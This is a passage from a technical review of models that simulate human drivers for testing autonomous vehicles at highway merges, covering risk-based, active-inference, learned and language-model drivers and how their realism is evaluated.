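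People's habit of holding a plan could mislead an AV that estimates intentions. In the two-type example, a cooperative driver holds speed in 40% of time steps and a selfish one in 80%, so three steps at constant speed cut the probability that the driver is cooperative from 50% to 11%. If the steps are short, the AV will count one delayed reaction as three separate pieces of evidence that the driver is selfish.

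Siebinga and colleagues also object that game-theoretic models leave out communication. This omission matters a lot when such a model simulates the other driver. In Sadigh and colleagues' calculation, the human responds to the AV's plan as if they already knew it. A simulated driver with that knowledge can never misread a hesitant or ambiguous AV, so testing with one cannot show whether the AV's movements are clear.

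People who build these controllers can reply that a planner needs only predictions that lead it to the right manoeuvre, not a true account of how people decide. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) offer some support for this in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*. They simulated an AV on a three-lane road with trucks ahead in the middle and right lanes. To do well, the AV had to merge left in front of a human driver and get that driver to make room. One version of the AV modelled the human as maximising a reward, while another used a neural network that learned to predict human actions without that assumption.

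When the assumption was correct, the reward-based AV needed less data to do well. It also remained useful when Swamy and colleagues changed the simulated human so that the assumption was wrong, though its predictions were not necessarily more accurate than the neural network's. This was partly because its errors happened to suit a planner that looks only a short way ahead. In an earlier version of the task, where the AV came up behind a driver and tried to get them to move aside, most wrong predictions still led to the right plan.

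These experiments used only simulated humans, and Swamy and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to other tasks. The defence is still reasonable for a planner, which can act correctly on a wrong prediction, but it does not apply to a model that simulates the other driver in a test. If that model brakes when a person would not, a merge that ends safely in simulation may be unsafe on the road.

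The danger is greatest when developers use the same driver model for planning and testing. Swamy and colleagues did this on purpose in their first experiment, to see how well the reward-based AV could do if its assumptions about people were exactly right. A developer who tests a controller only against the driver model it plans with also measures this best case.

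## Simulating the other driver with models of belief, risk and communication

In the game-theoretic simulations, the human driver responds to the AV's plan as if they already knew it. In two newer kinds of driver model, the simulated driver instead sees only how the other vehicle moves, forms a belief about what it will do next, and acts on that belief even when it is wrong. An AV that hesitates or changes course can therefore mislead this driver, as it could mislead a person.

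Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) proposed the *Communication-Enabled Interaction* (CEI) framework in *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions*. It builds on *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model* (Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink, 2020), in which a single simulated driver kept perceived risk below a fixed level. This was enough to produce human-like driving in seven situations, including curves, car-following and overtaking. The CEI framework extends the idea to two drivers who influence each other and combines it with satisficing, so a driver accepts a plan as long as it seems safe enough.

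### The loop inside each simulated driver

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, turned the framework into a working model of the Delft merge. Each simulated driver has a plan, which is a single constant acceleration for the next six seconds. The model chooses the acceleration with the lowest cost:

cost = sum over the plan of [(speed − preferred speed)² + acceleration²]

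The model accounts for safety only through a limit on perceived risk, and this cost has no term for collisions. A driver who perceives little risk therefore just holds the preferred speed.

Twenty times a second, the driver observes the other vehicle's position, speed and acceleration. The model treats position and acceleration as known exactly but adds an error to the speed:

new speed estimate = old estimate + 0.5 × (true speed − old estimate) + random error

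Because of this error, the same simulated driver may brake in one trial and accelerate in another that starts identically, as people did. Drivers in the model communicate only through their vehicles' movement. They have no turn signals and do not exaggerate movements to make their intentions clearer.

From these observations the driver forms a belief, which is a set of probability distributions for where the other vehicle will be at each quarter-second of the next six seconds. With t as the time ahead:

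expected position = current position + speed × t + ½ × average recent acceleration × t²

spread of position = ½ × spread of acceleration × t²

(spread of acceleration)² = (⅓ m/s²)² + variance of recent accelerations

"Spread" here means standard deviation, and "recent" means the last four seconds. The ⅓ comes from assuming that almost all accelerations stay within a comfortable 1 m/s². The model then averages this bell curve with one that has three times the variance, which leaves some probability for surprises such as emergency braking. The article prints the formula for the spread of position with units that do not match, so the version here is derived from the constant-acceleration motion it describes.

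Perceived risk is the probability, according to this belief, that the two vehicles will collide if the driver follows the current plan. If the risk rises above an upper threshold, the driver makes a new plan that brings it below 80% of a lower threshold. Once the risk has stayed below the lower threshold for 1.6 seconds, the driver plans a return to the preferred speed that keeps the risk below 60% of the upper threshold. If no plan meets the limit, the driver brakes fully if behind the other vehicle and accelerates fully if ahead.

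Each driver has personal base values for both thresholds, which shift slightly with the situation:

threshold = base value + λ₁ × relative position + λ₂ × relative speed + λ₃ × relative position × relative speed

The λ values, which are the same for every driver, represent the custom that the driver behind has more responsibility for avoiding a collision. Being 4 metres behind at equal speeds lowers a driver's upper threshold by only 0.012, while the base values range from 0.488 to 0.736 across the 18 drivers. In the model, who acts therefore depends much more on the drivers' personal tolerance for risk than on this custom.

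### One merge through the loop

Pair 3 in the Delft experiment had one of the larger differences in tolerance, with an upper threshold of 0.488 for the left driver and 0.631 for the right. Suppose both cars leave the tunnel side by side at 10 m/s, 50 metres from the merge point. The calculation below uses the model's published settings, but leaves out the random errors and includes only the risk at the merge point.

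Each driver plans to hold speed and expects the other to do the same. The spread of the other car's predicted position five seconds ahead is about 4.2 metres. The cars collide if their front bumpers are within 4.5 metres of each other. The probability of this is 72% under the narrower curve and 47% under the wider one. The average, 59%, is above the left driver's threshold but below the right driver's, so only the left driver makes a new plan.

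The left driver's lower threshold is 0.058, so the new plan has to bring the risk below about 0.046. Braking at 1 m/s² is enough, because the left car would still be 8 metres short of the merge point when the plan ends. After one second of braking, the left car is half a metre behind and 1 m/s slower. The right driver now expects it to be about 6.5 metres behind at the merge point. Their perceived risk falls to roughly 0.32, and they keep the same speed.

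The left driver's risk is now close to zero. After 1.6 seconds the left driver stops braking, plans a gradual return to 10 m/s and merges second. The speed trace falls in a straight line, turns sharply and rises in another straight line. The real drivers in pair 3 behaved much the same way.

A researcher can also use just one of the two simulated drivers and let an AV control the other vehicle. Suppose the AV keeps switching between accelerating and braking at 1 m/s². Its average acceleration is zero, but the variance triples the spread of the simulated driver's belief. If the two vehicles are due to arrive level, the perceived risk falls from 0.59 to about 0.21, because the belief now covers many positions where no collision would happen. If the AV is due to arrive 12 metres behind, the perceived risk rises from about 0.09 to 0.16. The simulated driver therefore perceives less risk from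 an erratic AV on a collision course than from a steady one. This seems unlikely to be true of people, so low perceived risk in the model is not good evidence that an AV's movements are clear.

### How well it fits the Delft drivers

Siebinga and colleagues ran one simulation for each of the 990 human trials. The simulated drivers collided 29 times and the human drivers 28 times. The true collision rates may differ more than these counts suggest, because 28 collisions in 990 trials are compatible with a rate anywhere between about 2% and 4%. The average gap at the merge was 4.8 metres in the simulations and 4.5 metres among human drivers. The largest change from the initial speed in each trial was on average 0.31 m/s greater in the simulations.

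The model also reproduced differences between drivers. When one person in a pair did nearly all the braking and accelerating, the corresponding simulated driver did too. In the simulation, projected headway affected the merging order about as strongly as it did among people, and the time needed to resolve the conflict varied with the starting conditions in the same way.

Relative speed had too little influence on which simulated driver went first. The difference from human behavior is clearest when the vehicles are due to arrive together and the faster one is catching up. People in the faster car almost always ended up second, but simulated drivers in that position went first more often. Simulated drivers may therefore yield less readily than people would when a slower AV merges ahead of them.

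Although the model predicted the overall average gap well, it also made some of the smaller gaps too large and some of the larger ones too small. A larger difference in starting speed had opposite effects on how much people and simulated drivers changed their speed, and Siebinga and colleagues do not know why people behave this way. In a few simulated merges, a vehicle stopped completely, which no person did.

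Some of this agreement may come from fitting the model to the human data. The model has two base thresholds for each of the 18 drivers, six λ values shared by all, and ten settings that the researchers chose by hand. They estimated the thresholds and λ values from the same 990 trials, using only how much each driver's speed had changed one second after the tunnel exit. They took some of the hand-chosen settings from earlier research and tuned others, including the size of the random errors and the 1.6-second delay, so that the model's behavior resembled the human data.

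Using only the first second counts in the model's favour, because the gaps and most of the interaction came later. But much about the order can already be inferred from the first second, since one driver usually began by speeding up and the other by slowing down. A more demanding test would fit the model to some pairs of drivers, or some starting conditions, and predict behaviour in the rest.

The straight-line speed traces are even weaker evidence, because any simulated driver who holds one acceleration until the next plan will produce them. Siebinga (2024) explains in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic* that the Delft experiment inspired changes to the earlier model, including the use of constant acceleration between decisions. The model also explains when the corners in the traces occur, where the driver changes acceleration, and this is more informative.

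Siebinga and colleagues argue that a model which matches decisions, safety margins and pedal use at once has probably captured the mechanisms behind human merging. Matching all three makes a chance fit less likely. However, they do not report how well a game-theoretic model with as many adjustable values would fit the same trials, so the data do not yet show that belief and risk are the right explanation. For testing an AV, it matters more whether the model still behaves like a person when the other vehicle moves in ways the Delft drivers never did.

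### Moving the model to a highway

Siebinga, Mohammad and Zgonnikov (2025), in *Modeling Human Driver Behavior During Highway Merging Using the Communication-Enabled Interaction Framework*, built a version with steering, two parallel lanes and a 300-metre merging lane. The highway driver now has right of way. To represent this, they gave the merging driver a slightly lower average risk threshold (0.625 compared with 0.65), so that the merging driver tends to act first.

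Drivers now watch three kinds of risk: hitting the other vehicle, leaving the road, and driving along a lane marking without changing lanes. The belief also has to cover which lane the other vehicle will be in. The highway driver assumes that a lane change has begun once the merging car's heading turns more than 1.1 degrees towards the highway. Before then, the highway driver expects a merge with a probability that grows along the lane:

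merging probability = 1 − e^(−4 × (distance along the merging lane ÷ lane length)²)

This gives 22% a quarter of the way along and 63% at the halfway point. A highway driver in this model can therefore respond to a car on the ramp before it starts to move over, unlike a driver simulated with the plain Intelligent Driver Model.

The researchers ran 900 simulations, 100 for each of nine starting conditions. The merging car started 130 metres before the end of its lane. The highway car was travelling at 100 km/h and started 20, 30 or 40 metres behind the merging car, which was 20, 30 or 40 km/h slower. In more than 700 runs, the highway driver kept the same speed throughout. In some of the others, the highway driver slowed to let the merging car in, most often when both the gap and the speed difference were largest.

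In the simulation, merging cars that went first were on average 21.3 metres ahead of the highway car, measured front to front, when they crossed the line. Those that went second were on average 7.8 metres behind it. Each car was 4.4 metres long, so the gap between them was 3.4 metres. Drivers on real roads accept smaller gaps when they merge behind another vehicle, and then gradually drop back. The simulated drivers did the same without being programmed to.

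An earlier driving-simulator study by Baumann and colleagues provided the comparison for merging order. In both the model and the study, the merging driver was more likely to go first when the initial gap was larger and less likely when the speed difference was larger. But the results differed substantially in three of the nine conditions. The speed difference again had too little effect in the model, less than half its effect on people. The comparison was also loose, because Baumann's participants made a single decision about whether to merge and did not interact with another driver.

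Siebinga and colleagues took this version's parameter values from earlier studies or adjusted them by hand until the behaviour looked human, without formally fitting the model to data. They found that the merging order was extremely sensitive to the size of the simulated drivers' errors in observing the other car. When the errors were too small, the merging driver always went first in some conditions, and when they were too large, there were unrealistically many collisions. An estimate of an AV's collision rate from this model would therefore depend partly on the chosen error size.

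They also found no evidence that the highway driver's risk threshold affected who went first. The thresholds varied very little, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the threshold may still matter. A merging test would need a convincingly stubborn highway driver, and nobody has yet shown that raising the threshold produces one.

### Active inference: progress and information

Real drivers sometimes act just to gather information, for example when they check a mirror before moving over, but a driver in the CEI model never does. *Active inference*, a theory from computational neuroscience, treats gathering information as part of the same choice as braking or accelerating. Engström, Wei and colleagues (2023) used the theory in *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* to model how drivers balance progress against caution.

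The simulated driver considers many possible sequences of actions, called policies, and predicts what would follow from each over the next few seconds. It then chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*:

expected free energy = −(pragmatic value) − (epistemic value)

Pragmatic value measures how well the expected observations match what the driver wants, such as travelling near the speed limit without hitting anything. Epistemic value measures how much the driver expects to learn. In symbols:

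G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[D(Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π))]

Here π is the policy, o stands for future observations and s for the true state of the road, including things the driver cannot see. P(o) is high for observations the driver prefers. Q(s | π) is the driver's belief before the observations and Q(s | o, π) is the belief after them. D measures how different the two beliefs are, and E is the average over everything the driver thinks might happen. The more a glance is likely to change the driver's beliefs, the higher its epistemic value, so a glance at something the driver already knows has almost none.

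Suppose a highway driver is unsure whether a car on the ramp will yield, and one look would settle it. The look has a value of ln 2, or 0.69, if the driver thinks the chances are even, but only 0.20 if the driver is already 95% sure. The driver looks if this value exceeds the penalty for lost progress or added danger.

Engström and colleagues applied the model to passing an object that might hide a pedestrian, and to glancing between the road and a phone. The same formula produced plausible caution in both cases, without a separate rule for each. The balance between seeking information and achieving preferred outcomes still depends on how strong the modeller makes the driver's preferences. In the later two-driver model described below, driving 1 m/s away from the preferred speed carries a penalty of 12.5 per time step, far more than the value, on the same scale, of the answer to any yes-or-no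 question.

Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, compared a single-driver version of the model with human data from published reviews and two driving-simulator studies. The data covered three emergencies: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the driver's lane, and another car failing to yield at an intersection. The model closely reproduced when people responded, which manoeuvre they chose and how they carried it out. This is good evidence that it can simulate a driver's response to sudden danger, but none of the three situations was a merge, and the other car followed a fixed script.

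### Two active-inference drivers at an intersection

*Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) models two such drivers interacting. Each tries to predict what the other will do, and the model gives them three ways to become more certain. They can watch how the other car moves (implicit communication). They can expect the other driver to follow traffic rules. They can also communicate explicitly, by asking whether the other driver will yield or by signalling that they will yield themselves.

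The model represents a rule by giving less weight to predicted futures that break it. If a driver believes they have priority, the model gives a low weight to futures in which the other car enters the intersection first. A yielding signal has a similar effect. Asking carries a small fixed penalty of 0.125, so by the model's formula a driver asks unless already about 97% sure of the answer.

Each simulated driver keeps its current plan until a running total of surprise reaches a threshold, then makes a new one. The total grows with each time step, and grows faster when the current plan is likely to turn out badly. The time it takes to reach the threshold gives the drivers realistic reaction times, whereas a driver in the 2024 CEI model replans as soon as the risk exceeds a threshold.

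The test used a simulated intersection of two single-lane roads rather than a merge. Both cars approached at 10 m/s, one starting 65 metres away and the other 65 to 90 metres away, and Schumann and colleagues ran each starting position 50 times. When the drivers could rely only on each other's movements, a lead of 5 metres or more always determined which car went first. When the cars started at equal distances, nearly half the runs ended in deadlock, with both cars stationary and each driver expecting the other to go.

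When neither car started with a lead, adding stop signs and a rule that the first to arrive goes first cut the deadlock rate to 20%. But these changes also introduced some deadlocks when one car had a clear lead. Sometimes each driver thought the other had arrived first. In other runs, the driver behind braked so late that they reached their stop sign first and took priority. Explicit communication without the signs and rule resolved every conflict. When all three were combined, there were no deadlocks if the cars started level, but there were a few in other runs.

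Schumann and colleagues did not compare these results with human data. The closest human comparison is the level start in the Delft simulator, where no driver came to a complete stop. The Delft cars were joining one lane rather than crossing, so the driver who yielded could simply follow, but nearly 50% deadlock still looks too high for people. The researchers also gave speed more weight in the simulated drivers' decisions, to prevent deadlocks where rules or signals had already removed the danger. This adjustment may partly explain the low deadlock rates with rules and signals.

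### When the other driver breaks a rule or gives a false signal

To test misplaced trust, Schumann and colleagues programmed one car to signal that it would yield while driving on at constant speed. In one run, the simulated driver of the other car started 4 metres ahead. After 4.4 seconds, the driver accepted the signal and accelerated slightly. The longer the signalling car kept its speed, the harder it would have had to brake to yield, and the driver gradually stopped believing the signal. The driver braked at 5.8 seconds, too late to avoid a collision.

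Collisions happened mostly when the simulated driver started between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres ahead. With a longer lead the driver got through first, and with a shorter one the danger was apparent early enough to brake. A test of false signals could miss these collisions if the driver only ever started level or 10 metres ahead.

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) simulates a driver on a priority road when another driver ignores a give-way sign. The driver with priority had a lead of 3.25 metres and at first treated a collision as practically impossible. After about three seconds, the driver began to lose that confidence because the other car wasn't braking. In some runs the driver gave up priority and braked in time, while in others the driver reacted too late and the cars collided.

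The same mechanism could matter on a ramp. Suppose a highway driver has priority and an AV slows as if to yield, then accelerates into the gap. A driver who trusts the priority rule will still expect the AV to yield for a moment after it starts accelerating. This extrapolates from the intersection, since neither study simulated a merge. The 2024 CEI driver doesn't rely on the priority rule, because it expects only that the other car will roughly continue its recent movement. Its expectation could still lag behind the change, as its memory covers four seconds.

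### Choosing between the models

| | CEI, simplified merge (2024) | CEI, highway merge (2025) | Active inference, two drivers (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a driver expects of the other | Recent movement continues | Recent movement continues, with a possible lane change | Recent movement continues, within traffic rules and signals |
| What triggers a new plan | Risk above a personal threshold | Risk above a personal threshold | Accumulated surprise |
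| Does a driver act to learn more? | No | No | Yes, by asking the other driver |
| Comparison with people | The nine pairs used for fitting | A separate study of one-off decisions | None |
| Steering | No | Yes | Very little, by design |

For a simple merge, the 2024 CEI model has by far the best evidence, because it is the only one of the three that researchers have compared in detail with two people merging. The 2025 version suits a real ramp better, but its merging order is too unreliable for it to be the only simulated driver in a test. Active inference has good evidence from human drivers in emergencies, and it includes traffic rules, which the 2024 CEI model lacks. However, its only evidence for two drivers interacting is simulations that look plausible.

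Both lines of work have industry links. Nissan partly funded the CEI research. Waymo, whose robotaxis would need such tests, employs three of the six researchers behind the two-driver model and funded part of the work at Delft.

The 2024 CEI model simulates a 14.2-second merge in about 2.6 seconds on an ordinary four-core processor, so all 990 trials take around 43 minutes. Siebinga and colleagues warn that the 2025 version is complex and slow compared with traditional traffic models. Active inference is likely to need more computation, because a simulated driver has to consider many possible futures for each candidate policy. Priority rules add to the computation because whether the other driver is obeying one depends on what the first driver does, so the model has to predict the other car's movements again for every policy. Schumann and colleagues describe the increase as substantial but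 give no running times.

Adapting the models to new drivers may take more effort than running them. A recorded merge gives little information about a person's risk threshold, because it shows only whether the risk was high enough to make the driver act. Siebinga and colleagues had 110 merges from each person and still call their fitting method imprecise. They expect fitting to become harder once drivers can steer. A researcher who wanted to add older or more cautious drivers to a test would need many repeated merges from each of them, which traffic recordings rarely provide.

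## Simulating the other driver with learned models and language models

The models of belief and risk need many merges from each driver they imitate. A neural network can instead learn from recordings of thousands of drivers who each merge once, and researchers do not have to specify what drivers believe or how much risk they accept. But they cannot easily tell from the network itself how the simulated driver will behave towards an AV, so how far they can trust it depends heavily on how they test it.

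### How a prediction model is trained and scored

A trajectory-prediction model forecasts where a vehicle will go next. CSP-LSTM, a neural network from 2018 that became a common benchmark, takes three seconds of a vehicle's movement and its neighbours' movements and predicts the vehicle's next five seconds. During training, software compares each prediction with what the recorded driver did and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Researchers then score the network on recordings it did not train on, usually with one of these measures:

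average displacement error = mean distance between predicted and recorded positions over all time steps

final displacement error = the same distance at the last time step

root mean square error = √(mean of the squared distances)

All three treat each vehicle separately, so a prediction with the wrong merging order can score better than one with the right order. Suppose a merging car and a highway car start side by side at 20 m/s. In the recording, the merging car accelerates at 0.5 m/s² and the highway car brakes at 0.5 m/s², so after four seconds the merging car is 8 metres ahead. One model swaps the two drivers' actions. Another predicts the order and the gap exactly but overestimates both cars' accelerations by 1.2 m/s². The table compares positions once a second for four seconds.

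| | Merging car after 4 s | Highway car after 4 s | Average error | Final error | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | 84 m | 76 m | | | Merging car |
| Swapped prediction | 76 m | 84 m | 3.75 m | 8.0 m | Highway car |
| Fast prediction | 93.6 m | 85.6 m | 4.5 m | 9.6 m | Merging car |

The swapped prediction wins on both scores, although a highway driver simulated this way would refuse to yield where the real one gave way.

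A model trained to minimise squared error can predict a merge that no driver would attempt. Suppose the merging car and the highway car each go first in half of the recordings, and the car in front ends up at 84 metres and the other at 76. For either car, predicting 84 metres gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 64 the other half, an average of 32, while predicting 80 metres gives 16 every time. The best single prediction for each car is therefore 80 metres, which puts both cars in the same place.

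Newer models avoid this by predicting several possible futures with a probability for each. Researchers often score only the most accurate prediction, even if the model gave it a low probability. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues, 2025) checked whether predictions had the vehicles passing in the right order, by calculating whether the line between two vehicles turned clockwise or anticlockwise as they passed. It compared AgentFormer, a neural network that predicts five futures, with a formula that assumes every vehicle keeps its speed and heading. The most accurate of AgentFormer's five predictions had a lower average error than the formula's prediction, 2.86 metres against 3.64. But AgentFormer's most probable prediction had the right order 74% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the formula.

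This test covered only 41 pairs of vehicles, so the difference may not hold up. Of the 16,756 pairs that Hugenholtz and colleagues examined in the full dataset, just 351 (2.1%) had paths that came together within six seconds of each other. Because the relevant cases are so rare, an average over all traffic mostly measures how well a model predicts vehicles that are not in conflict.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) argues, by contrast, that error-based scores are often sufficient in simple settings with little interaction, such as highways. That seems right for cars cruising in their lanes. But because cruising involves so little interaction, a low average error on highway traffic is weak evidence of how a model behaves at the on-ramp.

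### Checking for human behaviour instead

Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond RMSE*, proposed treating a model's predictions as a behavioural researcher would treat data from people. They looked for a pattern in recorded driving, then ran the same analysis on the predictions. They had tried an early version on one network in 2021, and now compared three models on the two California freeways in the NGSIM recordings:

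- CSP-LSTM learns directly from the movements of the vehicle and its neighbours.
- IPBT combines candidate paths and speed profiles, then revises predictions in which vehicles would collide.
- BIP-KM infers where a driver is heading from how well the recent movement fits a path to each possible goal. It ignores the other vehicles.

The researchers trained all three models on 70% of the data and ran the behavioural checks on the remaining 30%, which contained 2,935 vehicles, 258 of them from the on-ramps. At five seconds, the root mean square error was 4.5 metres for CSP-LSTM, 5.6 for IPBT and 6.2 for BIP-KM.

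They first checked whether the vehicle that was ahead in time went first. For each merge, they calculated a lead time at one to five seconds beforehand:

lead time = (highway vehicle's distance to the merge point ÷ its speed) − (merging vehicle's distance ÷ its speed)

In the recordings, a vehicle with a clear lead always went first. All three models reproduced this pattern with an R² above 0.99 on both freeways (1 would be an exact match). But BIP-KM did so without taking the other vehicle into account. Passing this check therefore shows that a model extrapolates movement well, but it is little evidence that the model has learned how drivers respond to each other.

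The models did worse on courtesy lane changes, in which a highway driver moves over for a merging vehicle. Srinivasan and colleagues defined a conflict as the two vehicles being due at the merge point within a second of each other. On US-101, human drivers changed lanes significantly more often in conflicts than at other times, counting from five seconds before the merge. None of the models showed this difference.

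The evidence for the human pattern is itself weak, since it was the only significant result among ten comparisons (five time windows on two freeways). Ten independent comparisons would produce at least one significant result by chance about 40% of the time. The number of lane changes is more informative. CSP-LSTM predicted very few near the ramp, always fewer than the other two models, despite having the lowest position error. This is probably because most drivers stay in their lane, so a model can keep its average error low by predicting that nearly everyone will.

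The third behaviour was moving to a faster lane when catching up with the car ahead. CSP-LSTM and BIP-KM reproduced it fairly well on US-101, but IPBT did not. On I-80, which was more congested, all three models failed at every time window longer than one second.

Srinivasan and colleagues also counted how often a vehicle came within 30 centimetres of another. This happened in under 1% of the models' predictions, but more often than among the human drivers. The other vehicles only followed their recorded paths and could not react, so some of these near-contacts may be false alarms. Still, the models failed to leave adequate gaps around vehicles that were moving normally.

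Laughter's predictor for merging areas also shows that position error can fall without the predictions becoming safer. Retraining it on drone recordings of a Chinese expressway cut its average position error over one second at another site from 4.1 to 0.87 metres, but the share of predictions that would require braking harder than 3.4 m/s² stayed at about 32%. Without the same figure for the real drivers, we can't tell how much of that 32% is due to the network's errors.

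### What newer traffic models do differently

Developers of learned traffic models have since changed how they score and train them. The best-known score, from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, compares patterns of behaviour rather than positions alone. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) describes its nine components, which cover how vehicles move, how they interact and where they are on the road. A model generates many versions of each recorded scene and scores well if the real speeds, distances and times to collision would be likely among them. It loses points if its simulated drivers always leave unnaturally large gaps or follow too closely.

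This is a much better test of realism than average error, but none of the components records who went first or whether a driver moved over for someone. A model can also score well and still collide often. In *RLFTSim* (2026), a model with a realism score of 0.779 had a collision rate of 4.9%. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) compares recent models, and the highest score among them is 0.786.

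The main change in training is that simulated drivers now often practise in closed loop, where they must deal with the consequences of their mistakes. In *self-play*, many copies of one driver learn by trial and error as they drive among one another. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, rewarded each copy for reaching its destination and penalised it for colliding or leaving the road. Drivers trained this way tended to rush and squeeze through narrow gaps. The researchers then added a penalty for driving differently from a second network, which had learned to imitate just 30 minutes of real driving.

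They tested the results among replayed human traffic, mostly away from highways:

| Simulated driver | Human data | At-fault collisions | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with imitation penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART, trained by imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 0.755 |

SMART had the best realism score but more than twice the collision rate of the driver trained on 30 minutes of data. The penalty also slowed the self-play drivers, whose trips went from 38 time steps to 64. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest that this makes them more like people, who settle for a good enough arrival time instead of trying to arrive as early as possible. But in the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. A contested merge probably resembles those scenes more than it resembles ordinary traffic.

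Qiu, Saviolo and colleagues (2026) applied self-play to highways in *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation*. They trained simulated drivers entirely on computer-generated scenes and tested them on 512 highly interactive scenes from exiD. The drivers reached their goals without a collision 96.3% of the time, and their average position error was 2.4 metres, compared with 6.6 for an earlier self-play model. A researcher can set each vehicle's target speed, range of acceleration and type (car or articulated truck). This is useful for merging tests because the AV can face the same conflict with a sluggish truck and then with a quick car.

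Qiu and colleagues use a training rule that may cause trouble at a ramp. When two vehicles collide, it penalises only the one that is clearly behind, or both if neither is. Like AETHER's rule for assigning fault, this excuses a merging driver who cuts in just ahead of a faster car. The merging driver still has other reasons to avoid a crash, such as the reward for reaching the goal, but the rule teaches the car behind to take most of the responsibility for avoiding one.

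*Apollo World* (November 2026) shows how priorities have shifted from position accuracy towards avoiding collisions. Further training by trial and error reduced its simulated drivers' collision rate from 1.51% to 0.60%, but raised their average position error from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. A researcher choosing by position error alone would have kept the earlier version, which had more than twice the collision rate.

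Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, trained simulated AVs among various models of human drivers built from highD. The models' realism scores did not consistently predict which ones would produce the best AVs. In some cases, training with a different driver model from the one used in the test worked better than training with the same one. A developer may therefore want one set of simulated drivers for training and another, chosen for realism, for testing.

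### Two language models in the Delft scenario

A general-purpose language model, the kind behind chatbots, could in principle drive in any scenario a researcher can describe in words. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, published in April 2026, tested this with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which was trained on the task. In each merge, two copies of the same model drove the two cars in the simplified Delft scenario.

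Once a second, each copy received a prompt with both cars' speeds, the distance between them, the distance to the merge point, the last two seconds of movement and the rest of the copy's previous plan. The prompt included instructions to avoid collisions, drive like a human, keep a conservative distance and reassess regularly. The model had to choose between going first and yielding, give a short reason, and list 20 accelerations covering the next four seconds, up to 2.5 m/s² in either direction. The simulator carried out the first second of the plan before prompting the model again.

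Each model drove 110 trials, ten in each of the 11 Delft conditions. The last two rows of the table follow from the study's regressions.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials ending in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge, without collisions | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Typical deviation from initial speed | 0.66 m/s | 1.34 m/s | 0.70 m/s |
| Merges in which both drivers changed speed substantially | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |
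| Chance that left goes first with a 4 m projected headway at equal speeds | 98% | 99% | 89% |
| Chance that left goes first when due to arrive level but 0.8 m/s faster | 5% | 50% | 86% |

Like people, both models gave an advantage to the vehicle with the larger projected headway, but neither handled relative speed as people do. When the left car was catching up and due to arrive at the same time as the other car, it went first about half the time with o3 and usually with Gemini. The researchers suggest that models may not be able to reason about position and speed together from a text description alone, but that biases in the training data could also be the cause.

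Gemini's average gap is a good example of how an average can mislead. It almost exactly matches the human one, but it excludes the 28 trials in which Gemini crashed. If we count each collision as a gap of zero, the average falls to 2.9 metres for Gemini and only to 3.7 for people. (The study's human average is lower than the 4.5 metres that Siebinga and colleagues reported from the same experiment, probably because they calculated the gap differently.)

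The evidence that o3 was safer than people comes mainly from its gaps and speed changes. It had no collisions in 110 trials, but a driver with the human collision rate would have about a 4% chance of doing the same, so that result is only suggestive. Its gap was more than twice the human average, which is much harder to explain by chance.

The speed traces of both models consisted mostly of straight lines, like those of the human drivers. To find out which behaviours depended on the prompt, the researchers removed seven parts of it, one at a time. Gemini no longer produced straight-line traces when the prompt left out its previous plan, so the resemblance came partly from the prompt. That change also reduced Gemini's collision rate to 16%, and removing the instruction to drive like a human reduced it to 15%. Removing either the recent history or the choice between going first and yielding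 raised it to 38%.

Removing the previous plan or the explicit choice made the effect of relative speed on o3 more like its effect on human drivers. The model's average gap stayed above 9 metres in every version, even without the instruction to keep a conservative distance. The smaller differences are uncertain. The study reports 55 trials for each removal, but some of its collision rates, such as 0.91%, are possible only with 110 trials.

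The same change to the prompt affected the two models differently, so a researcher cannot assume that a prompt tuned for one model will work for another, including the newer models that have since superseded both. No one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models, and these results are a poor guide to how current models would drive. A newer model might handle relative speed well, but it would need the same checks, including the comparison with human drivers, before researchers could use it to simulate a human driver.

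Simulating drivers with a language model is also expensive. The cars take about ten seconds to cover the track after the tunnel, so at one query a second, each simulated driver needs about ten queries per merge. Testing an AV in 100,000 merges would take around a million queries, and simulating a real highway would probably require more than one query a second.

### Drivers who are too safe or too dangerous

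Gemini's crashes are an obvious problem for a test, but o3's caution could be just as misleading. Suppose an AV enters the highway at 24 m/s, 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, and holds its speed. If the highway driver brakes immediately, 0.9 m/s² is enough to avoid a collision. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs 1.6 m/s², which is still comfortable. One who looks away for three seconds has 2 metres left, needs 9 m/s², and will probably crash.

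If the simulated driver always responds within 1.5 seconds, the AV can make this merge a million times in simulation without a collision. If one real driver in 1,000 looks away for three seconds at the wrong moment, a million real merges will include about 1,000 emergencies. Running more simulations with the same simulated driver would not reveal the problem, and a developer might conclude from the collision-free record that the manoeuvre was safe.

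A simulated driver who always makes room can hide an AV's hesitation on the ramp, as replayed traffic can. When the AV is on the highway and a cautious simulated driver is on the ramp, the AV rarely has to respond to a close cut-in.

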